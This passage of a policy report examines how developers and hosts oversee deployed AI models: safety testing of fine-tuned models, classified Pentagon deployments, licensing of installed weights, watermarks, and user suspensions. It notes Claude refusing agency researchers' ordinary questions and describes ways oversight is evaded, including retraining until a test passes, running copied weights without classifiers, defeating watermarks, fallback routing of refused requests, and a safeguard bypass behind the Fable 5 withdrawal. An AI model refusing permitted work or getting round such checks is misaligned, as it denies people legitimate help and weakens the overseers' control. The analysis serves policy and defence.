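Testing only the fine-tuned model can lead evaluators to attribute faults to fine-tuning that the original already had. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticises existing safety tests for measuring a single model at one point and proposes measuring the change instead. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. For each dataset that causes misalignment, it also includes a model trained on similar but harmless data, which helps separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of training itself. It also reports refusals, coherence and general ability, since a model that has become worse at everything may give bad answers without being misaligned.

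Detecting small changes takes many prompts. If the original model fails 1% of the time and fine-tuning doubles this to 2%, the host needs about 1,820 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Using the same prompts for both models may reduce this number somewhat.

Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose a host allows up to three failures in 300 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 15% chance of passing. If the customer retrains and resubmits it five times, and each version is equally unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. The customer may not be trying to cheat, since retraining is the obvious response to a failed test. The host could require a longer test after each failed one.

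The test can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model failed OpenAI's checks after training on data and settings that had previously passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. Unless the host records which version of the test it used, nobody can tell whether such a failure came from the model or the test.

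### Defences and what they cost

A fine-tuner can mix safety examples into its own data. AWS lets customers who fine-tune its Nova models add some of the data that Amazon used, including a category for responsible AI. AWS says mixing can prevent "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones, but doesn't say how much safety it preserves. If a fifth of the final mixture came from Amazon, a customer with 500 summaries would add 125 examples of similar length and pay about a quarter more for training. The customer would also have to test whether the extra examples made the model's summaries worse.

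*Unforgotten Safety* also treats the loss as forgetting and adapts methods designed to help models learn new tasks without losing old ones. These methods must be used during training, so a host can require them, but a developer can't impose them on someone who holds the weights.

Removing the harmful patterns during training had the best measured result, with no misaligned answers remaining. Coherence also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, but a model can write coherently without having learned the customer's task. Before adopting the method, the application's maker would want to compare the model's contract summaries with and without it. The method also requires someone to find the right patterns first. In a second study, by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), the same kind of intervention reduced misalignment at two other model sizes and with a different training method.

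Repairing a model after fine-tuning seems to work less well. *Activation Steering* adjusted the fine-tuned Llama model's internal activity towards honesty as it wrote its answers. Two versions of the method reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. The model's honesty score rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. A host that tested only honesty would have thought the model was better than the original, even though at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

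Further training on harmless data can leave problems too. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that responded to a picture with an unrelated skydiving scene. After more training, its answer was judgmental and stereotyped, and an automated judge's misalignment score fell from 95 to 55. One answer can't show how well the method works overall, but the paper also concludes that it only partially restored alignment.

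Repairing a model's weights is difficult, but a host can avoid this by using a filter outside the model. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes a separate model that checks Nova's answers, in addition to Nova's own safety training. After fine-tuning, the filter may have to catch many more harmful answers than before. Strict filters also block legitimate work, and a law firm handling abuse cases might need looser ones. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) says that customers with an approved business need can relax some of the controls, but not those that protect children and privacy. The host should then repeat its tests with the relaxed settings, since the fine-tuned model may have passed only because of the filter.

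### Who should test, pay and publish

Developers and fine-tuners can each argue that the other should run the tests. Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuners may lack the access or information they need to find and reduce the risks they have created, and that developers can't predict the effects of every possible modification.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the original model with standard benchmarks and publish the results, and that the fine-tuner test the modified model in the setting where people will use it. A new database would list original models and their modifications. Small companies would have simpler compliance duties but would still be liable for harm.

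This division makes sense for risks that depend on the setting. The maker of the contract application knows that leaving out a termination clause could cost a client money, and a general safety benchmark wouldn't check for it. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals on subjects the application's maker knows nothing about, and a small company is unlikely to have good test prompts on biological weapons. On a hosted service, the host is better placed to run these general tests because it can use the same prompts for every customer. It could include the cost in the price of training, as Microsoft appears to do, although testing thousands of versions thoroughly would still be expensive.

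Liability gives fine-tuners a reason to test. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm caused by defects. They would judge whether a modification is substantial by its likely consequences as well as by the compute used.

They also want developers to keep the original model, so that investigators can repeat a harmful request on it. If the original behaves well, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. The research on emergent misalignment complicates this, because if fine-tuning strengthens patterns that the original already contained, the developer may have contributed to the fault even though its model passes every test. An investigator could fine-tune several developers' original models on the same data and compare the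 results. If only one became misaligned, that would suggest the original model had contributed to the fault.

Another objection is that a fine-tuned model can be a trade secret, and publishing its test results might reveal what the customer is building. A company could publish less and still help outsiders judge its tests. For the contract application, it would be enough to publish the name of the original model, the kinds of harm tested, the number of independent prompts, and the failures in each category for both the original and the new version. None of this would reveal a client's contract. A law firm choosing between two applications could then see that one maker had tested 3,000 prompts and the other only 30.

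## Classified networks, private data centres and downloaded weights

A host that offers fine-tuning can test a customer's model and withdraw it if it fails the tests. A developer can do much less once its model runs on a classified network, in a customer's own data centre or on the computer of someone who downloaded it. The developer usually receives no live data from these places, so it has to rely on what it did before delivery, what the customer agreed to and what people tell it afterwards.

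### What Anthropic could see on classified networks

By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model on classified US systems. Scientific American reports that it arrived in late 2024 through a platform run by Palantir, a data company that works for the military. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

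Anthropic's access to these models became a legal question in 2026, after a dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

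A deployed model also stays unchanged until someone replaces it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

That left Anthropic able to control the model only through training and its usage policy. The policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

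On the first day of the Iran war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

A government inspector with the right clearance could still use the risk scores to choose which conversations to read, without showing Anthropic anything.

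### What OpenAI claims and what its contract confirms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI as having much more control than Anthropic had. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safety software around them, including classifiers that it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI won't install models on devices such as drones, where they might power autonomous weapons.

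OpenAI says this set-up lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. If so, OpenAI is an exception to the rule that a developer sees nothing on a classified network. But the company doesn't explain what the classifiers report, who receives the reports, or whether a cleared researcher who saw a violation could tell OpenAI's managers.

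The contract clauses that OpenAI published do not mention classifiers, cleared staff or the cloud. They let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", and they bar the models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. A clause added in March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

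OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies on surveillance and weapons even if they change later. In the published clauses, only the reference to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is to a dated version. The rest of the promise may depend on wording that OpenAI hasn't released.

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February confirms that its engineers will work alongside the military, including at combatant commands. Their job is to help government employees set up and use the system, which is different from checking what those employees do with it. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether the contract gives OpenAI the control the company describes.

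The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any of its active contracts with OpenAI.

A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date. In the amendment of 27 February, the section has the same heading, but the government redacted the text beneath it. OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it, but outsiders can't check it without the final text.

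### Google's terms

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The known terms of the contract come from a report by The Information, which CGTN (2026) summarises. Under these terms, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with the "full discretion" that OpenAI says it keeps over its safety software.

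The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence about the companies' terms, because the government hadn't yet released their contracts for classified networks.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Broad, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement on surveillance and weapons |
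| Control of safety filters | None for Anthropic after delivery | OpenAI, by its own account | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| What the developer sees | No prompts and no risk scores | Enough to verify its red lines, by its own account | Not public |
| Best available evidence | Facts undisputed in court | Some published clauses; the oversight section is redacted | Press reports about the contract |

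By May, eight companies had agreements to put AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as DefenseScoop (2026) reported from a Pentagon announcement.

### Whether a vendor should police lawful military use

The Pentagon told Anthropic in late 2025 to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then declared the company a *supply chain risk*, which let him exclude its products from military systems.

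The government's main argument is about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations that belong to the president and his appointees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to letting one private company set the military's rules, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

The other argument is about reliability. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty for commanders whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

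This argument is strong against a phone call in the middle of a battle but weaker against a fixed limit, because commanders know about the limit beforehand and can buy another model for the work it excludes.

Anthropic had a different reason for each of its two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, a technical judgement that a developer is well placed to make. On surveillance, it argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. The government has a better reply to the second argument, since Congress normally fills gaps in the law. But Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI.

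Some critics of military AI also don't want vendors to set the rules. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that decisions in warfare are a state's obligation, and that independent experts, not the companies that sell AI models, should assess the models' risks. Toh and Mullins write that the military mostly rents these models and has limited capacity to oversee them. If they are right, excluding the vendor from oversight could leave nobody able to oversee the models well.

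In August the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed its behaviour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The California order describes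 such refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Michael estimated in September that about 90% of classified work had already moved to other models, and he now wants several suppliers so that the military never depends on one, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

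A developer without network access can influence its model only through training and updates, and the D.C. ruling lets the government treat both as reasons to exclude the developer. Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI says it can update safety software while the system is in use. That would give OpenAI more control than Anthropic ever had. Either the Pentagon tolerates such control from a vendor that accepts "all lawful purposes", or OpenAI has less control than it claims.

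### Models installed in private data centres

Some private businesses want similar isolation. A hospital may want patient records to stay in its building, or a manufacturer may keep its designs on a network with no outside connection. Poolside's programming models can run on a customer's own processors.

The vendor of an installed model typically delivers the weights, the program that runs them and any classifiers. If the site has no network link, someone carries updates in on a disk. The vendor's remaining control depends on whether the customer can open the weight files. If the files are unencrypted, an administrator can copy them and run the model without the classifiers, and later measures will have little effect.

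Sealed hardware is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until the machine passes attestation and the developer's server releases the key. An isolated machine can't contact that server, so the key must be stored in a tamper-resistant chip inside the machine. The chip then stays in the customer's building, perhaps for years, which gives the customer plenty of time to attack it.

The machine can also log classifier scores and changes to its settings, but not prompts, for the developer to read later. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can delete or edit an entry in the middle without breaking the chain of hashes. A customer could still delete the most recent entries, so the protected hardware should also sign a running count of entries.

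A delayed log may arrive too late to stop an attack. Suppose the customer sends the log every 30 days, the developer takes seven days to review it, and a thief misuses the model for 21 days, starting on a random day. The thief would have a 53% chance of finishing before the developer had reviewed any record of the misuse. With weekly logs, the developer would finish the first relevant review within 14 days of the start of the misuse, though that review might cover only the thief's first few requests.

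An expiring licence lets the developer stop a model it can't reach. The program checks a signed file with an end date and stops when that date passes, unless the customer has installed a new file. The longer the licence, the longer a developer has to wait to cut off a customer.

| Licence length | Average wait before the model stops | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 1 |
| 90 days | 45 days | about 4 |
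| 30 days | 15 days | about 12 |

If licences are short, a courier's delay could shut down a hospital's system. A week's grace period would reduce that risk, but it would let a system run for up to a week after its licence expired. The customer could also set back the machine's clock, so the protected hardware should count running hours or requests instead of relying on the date.

Licence renewals are most useful when the developer attaches conditions to them. It could refuse to renew a licence until the customer hands over the log and installs the latest classifier. Customers that want better models have another reason to cooperate, because those arrive the same way. But a customer that is happy with its current model and has copied the weights needs neither the licence nor the updates.

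A military buyer would probably refuse an expiring licence. The Pentagon objected to the possibility of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation, and an expiring licence would disable the model on a known date.

### Why nobody can recall a download

Downloaded weights can run on a machine with no network connection, and whoever holds them can make more copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the release of weights one-directional, meaning that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them afterwards. A host can fix a hosted model for all its customers at once, while a fix to a downloaded model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

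The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. They acknowledge that developers can no longer see how people use a model once it is released, or trace misuse to its source, and that methods for monitoring such models remain underdeveloped. These admissions are more credible because Z.AI has a commercial interest in openness.

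Users with little technical skill can also misuse a model if a professional team strips out its safeguards and publishes a version they can download and run. The developer can't control what happens to the copies, so it would have to prevent the first modification.

### Copies on model-sharing sites and on rented machines

Public copies are the easiest to find because sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope list modified versions of popular models, often with a description of what changed. A developer can search these listings, test the variants that look dangerous and ask the site to remove them. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to move to these sites and to the businesses that deploy the models, since users no longer access the models through the developer.

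Public copies aren't a representative sample of modified models, because someone planning an attack has no reason to publish theirs. Removing a model's page also doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded the file.

The size of the largest models creates another opportunity for oversight. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it in memory requires at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so many will pay a company that already hosts the model or rent machines from a cloud provider. A company that hosts the model can check customers and run classifiers, much as AWS does. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying but may not see the prompts. Neither would see models that well-funded groups run on their own hardware, or smaller models that people run on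 ordinary computers.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A *fingerprint* shows which original model a variant came from. For example, a developer could train its model to answer a secret, meaningless question with a particular phrase. If an unfamiliar model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the original. Researchers who have both models' weights can also compare them directly.

A *watermark* marks a model's text. Suppose a developer secretly divides all words into two equal groups and makes its model favour one of them. In 1,000 words of ordinary text, about 500 would come from the favoured group, with a standard deviation of about 16. A text with 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence that the model wrote it. If someone then rewrote the text until only 520 of the words came from the group, the difference would be about 1.3 standard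 deviations, which often happens by chance.

On a hosted service, the provider can add a watermark as the model chooses each word. Someone running downloaded weights can skip this step, so the developer has to train the watermark into the weights, where further training can weaken or remove it. Tse and colleagues accept that determined users can defeat both watermarks and fingerprints, but argue that both make anonymous misuse harder.

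Neither watermarks nor fingerprints identify a person. If investigators found a watermark in a phishing email, they would learn which model probably wrote it, but not who ran the model or where. Checking a fingerprint also requires access to the suspect model, which a criminal running it privately won't provide. These methods are more useful for showing that a company has built a product on someone else's model, because customers can send questions to the product.

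Licence terms also have some force here. A developer that finds a business breaking its licence can demand that it stop. But people often drop the terms when they build on a model, as happened with the 314 StarCoder applications. A developer also can't enforce a licence against someone it can't find. Tse and colleagues do not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

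### Inferring misuse from hosted models

Developers can also watch for misuse of similar models that companies host. If criminals use a hosted model to write a new kind of phishing message, others are probably trying the same with downloaded models of similar ability. The comparison is closest when a developer hosts a model it has also published, as Z.AI does with GLM, because only the safeguards around it differ.

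A developer can learn what people attempt from misuse on its own service, but not how often they attempt it with downloaded copies. Suppose it finds 10 abusive accounts among 100,000 on its service, and 100,000 people have downloaded the same model. It can't conclude that 10 of those people are abusing the model. People who want to avoid monitoring are more likely to choose the download, which would make the true number higher. One download can also serve thousands of users, and many others are not used at all.

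The method will also miss misuse that depends on removing safeguards. If a hosted model refuses to help design a pathogen, the developer sees only failed attempts. Someone using a copy without safeguards may get much further, and the developer won't see that copy's output.

### What to do before release

Since most of these substitutes work poorly, Tse and colleagues focus more on what happens before a model is published. They want developers to judge a model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after further training, not by how it behaves when first published. An ability should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a hosted one.

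They consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. In the studies they cite, models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched afterwards, and performed as well on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Attempts to remove such knowledge from a finished model have been less reliable, and fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples reversed one such attempt.

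A developer can also release a model in stages. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered it through an API, and finally published the weights. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model.

### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights see the developer's absence as a benefit as well as a risk. A law firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to show a client's contract to anyone or worry about a 30-day storage rule. Hospitals benefit in the same way, and the model can also run in places without a reliable internet connection. Users can adapt the model to a language or profession that its developer ignored, and no vendor can cut them off.

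Open weights also let outsiders study the model itself. Some research on how models work requires the weights, and independent testers can use them to check a developer's claims without its permission. Security teams can use open models to look for flaws in their own software. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread power beyond a few companies and countries. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

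The risk a release adds depends on what people can already get. If a new model only matches others that anyone can download, withholding it would protect almost nobody. This argument is sound for a single release, but it can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend in capabilities as well as each new model.

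## Suspending access and handling disputes after an alert

A host can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, but nobody can recall a model that has been downloaded. Cutting off only the person responsible is harder, because someone first has to confirm the alert and find out whose requests caused it. The companies involved then have to choose an action, tell the people it affects, hear any appeal, and either restore access or end it.

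The table shows who can do this if the lawyer's application uses Claude Fable through a reseller's Bedrock account.

| Step | Who has the evidence | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | AWS, which stores the text; the reseller and the application's maker, if they keep logs | AWS |
| Find the user | The application's maker, which knows the person behind each account | The application's maker, once AWS and the reseller pass on the question |
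| Choose an action | AWS for the requests; the application's maker for the user's history | The maker can block the user, the reseller can block the application, and AWS can suspend the reseller |
| Notify those affected | Each company knows its own customers | Each company in turn |
| Hear an appeal | The user and the application's maker, who can explain the work | Whichever company imposed the block |
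| Restore or end access | The companies that investigated | Whichever company imposed the block |

Anthropic does not hold the text or control the account, so it can only ask AWS to act. On its own service, Anthropic would have the role that the table gives to AWS.

### From the alert to the user

A reseller that gets a list of suspicious prompt IDs from AWS needs records to match them against. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses to store an ID with every request so that they can find a disputed request later. It also suggests that Bedrock customers save prompts and answers in their own storage.

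A developer can take milder measures than suspension on its own service while someone checks the alert. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions to a conversation that looks like an attempt to write malware, stop Claude from answering, or disable a tool for a suspicious account. These measures do little damage if the alert is wrong.

To find the person responsible, the companies need a stable code for each user, called a *user identifier*. Anthropic recommends that businesses assign these codes but lets them decide whether to pass them on. The application's maker can look up a reported code and warn the user, or slow down or suspend their access.

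User identifiers are easy to implement badly. OpenAI's don't carry over from one of its APIs to another, so an application that sends them with ordinary requests but not with real-time ones leaves its real-time users anonymous. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests a code for each session, but blocking that code achieves little if the person can start another session.

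### One user among 10,000

Suppose a reseller serves 20 applications with 500 users each, and one of the 10,000 users is planning a cyberattack. The table compares three ways to stop that user for seven days.

| What is blocked | Other users cut off | Days of access they lose in total | What the host needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | 0 | A stable code for each user |
| The application | 499 | 3,493 | A code for each application |
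| The reseller | 9,999 | 69,993 | The reseller's account |

Without identifiers, the host sees a single customer sending all the requests. It can suspend all 10,000 users, or ask the reseller to find the one responsible and let the misuse continue in the meantime. If the reseller sends a separate code for each application, the host can suspend only the application involved and leave the other 19 running. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily suspend a whole organisation that doesn't identify its users. If the organisation does identify them, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

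Identifiers also limit the damage from false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one honest user in 10,000 each week. A reseller with 10,000 honest users would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in any week. If every alarm suspended the whole account for a week, the reseller could hardly stay in business. If identifiers allowed only the flagged user to be suspended, an average of one person a week would wrongly lose access.

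A blocked user may open a new account and get a new code. OpenAI tells its customers to prevent this, and suggests requiring a log-in and perhaps a credit card or ID. If an application asks only for an email address, a blocked user might be back within minutes. A dishonest reseller could also attach a new code to every request, so that no user appeared to misuse the model twice. The host therefore also has to count alerts across the reseller's whole account.

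Suspending the reseller makes sense if it ignores questions, keeps letting the same person back in or sends false codes. A suspension of a few hours may also be justified if an attack is under way and nobody can identify the attacker. But a reseller that finds and blocks the user quickly has done what the host wanted, and suspending its other 9,999 users would add almost no protection.

Some intermediaries can also weaken a block unintentionally. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, explains that Vercel's customers can list *fallback* models, which the service tries in order if Anthropic refuses a request to Fable. This helps a programmer whose harmless request triggered a classifier. But if the list includes another developer's model, the service can also send an attacker's refused request there. The user's identifier goes with the request, but the second developer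 can't tell from the identifier alone that the first one refused.

### Appeals

A customer first has to learn that there is a problem. AWS emails the account holder and may suspend the account if it gets no reply. OpenAI returns an error code that identifies a cybersecurity block. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Unless the application's maker explains why, the person using it may see only that it has stopped working.

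If customers think OpenAI has wrongly limited their access and can't wait for the seven-day suspension to end, OpenAI tells them to contact support. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks them to include the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short, redacted description of the task, and to leave out passwords and proprietary data.

That may be enough to correct an obvious mistake, but a security firm accused of attacking a network might need to show the whole conversation. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it for the appeal.

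The choice is hard for a law firm, which might have to reveal a client's secrets to get its access back. The firm could start with evidence that contains no client text, such as the user's role or written permission for a security test. If OpenAI needed more, an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the conversation and report only whether the work was legitimate. OpenAI doesn't offer such a review, but it would let customers appeal even if they can't share text with OpenAI.

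Neither AWS's abuse-detection rules nor OpenAI's cybersecurity rules set a deadline for deciding an appeal or refer it to anyone outside the company. This matters most to a user at the end of a long chain of companies. A lawyer, for example, would have to convince the application's maker, which would have to convince the reseller, which would have to convince AWS, and a seven-day suspension could easily end before all three were convinced.

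A mistaken block on one user can be harder to reverse than a suspension of all users, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier. The application's developer could give an innocent user a new identifier, but could also do this to help a real offender, so OpenAI would need a way to approve the replacement.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone at once. It had released them on Tuesday, 9 June. At about 1 p.m. Washington time that Friday, US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw them, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which cites a source who spoke to Axios. The source said the officials mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and Anthropic asked what the threat was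 so that it could fix it. An administration official instead stressed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened penalties. Lutnick warned that the models might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

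Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Similarly, a host might suspend a whole reseller that sends no user identifiers.

Anthropic couldn't itself switch off the copies on Bedrock. At 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the letter, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" to support compliance with the export control directive. The notice, recorded in Pingoru's log of service outages, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), doesn't give the time when the last customer lost access. GitHub (2026) also suspended Fable in Copilot, its programming assistant, that day. Older Claude models kept working on both services.

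AWS's quick response shows that a developer can get a model switched off on machines it doesn't control. But AWS had a government order to consider as well as Anthropic's request, so the case doesn't show that a host would act as quickly if a developer only suspected one of the host's paying customers.

### The dispute over the evidence

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose cloud business also hosted the models. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

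If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep these abilities from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat the comparison. The government may also have worried about what a better version of the bypass could unlock, which the comparison doesn't test.

More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the ban took a tool away from the people who protect computer systems while a Chinese competitor filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

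Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging such bypasses and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. This would give developers, hosts and governments a shared basis for deciding how urgently to act. But the criteria leave out the harm from switching off a model, so a high score alone can't show that a complete shutdown is the best response.

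### How access returned

Anthropic restored access in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of more than 100 US companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, while still negotiating wider access to Mythos. The first customers to regain access were organisations that Anthropic and the government could name, so knowing who customers are can shorten a shutdown as well as limit whom it affects.

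Anthropic promised to restore access through the cloud companies as quickly as possible. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tested Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Washington time on 1 July. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Fable answered requests sent through a US route, but those sent through a worldwide route failed, and another interface returned a message that the model didn't exist. Google Cloud and Microsoft customers also regained access soon after 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

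Customers got back the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's service sent blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 and told users when this happened. A business that had tested Fable in early June would have needed to test it again.

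### What dependent customers lost

Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that a research group at Ashoka University in India had to drop a plan to test Fable on medical questions. Aryan Grover, who runs a legal software start-up, worried that the US would restore Fable for Americans only and leave his team at a disadvantage. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* that teams lost access "with no warning and no recourse".

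These accounts don't measure the total disruption, which was probably smaller than if access had been suspended later. Fable had been available for only three days, and most customers could return to Opus 4.8. Akshat Jain, another start-up founder, pointed out that after a month, companies would have built work processes around the model and assigned staff and budgets to them.

Businesses can reduce the damage from a suspension by testing a second model in advance and keeping a way to switch to it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also advises them to look for software that calls a suspended model indirectly, for example through a name that always points to the newest version. A hospital or bank should check the replacement's answers before relying on it, because an automatic switch could keep the system running but make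 its answers worse.

Grover said his company might move more of its work to open-source models, which no developer or government could withdraw overnight. If many businesses did the same, developers could no longer monitor them or block individual dangerous users. A developer that wants customers to stay on hosted models therefore has a reason to keep suspensions narrow and appeals quick.

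## Inspecting deployers as their number grows

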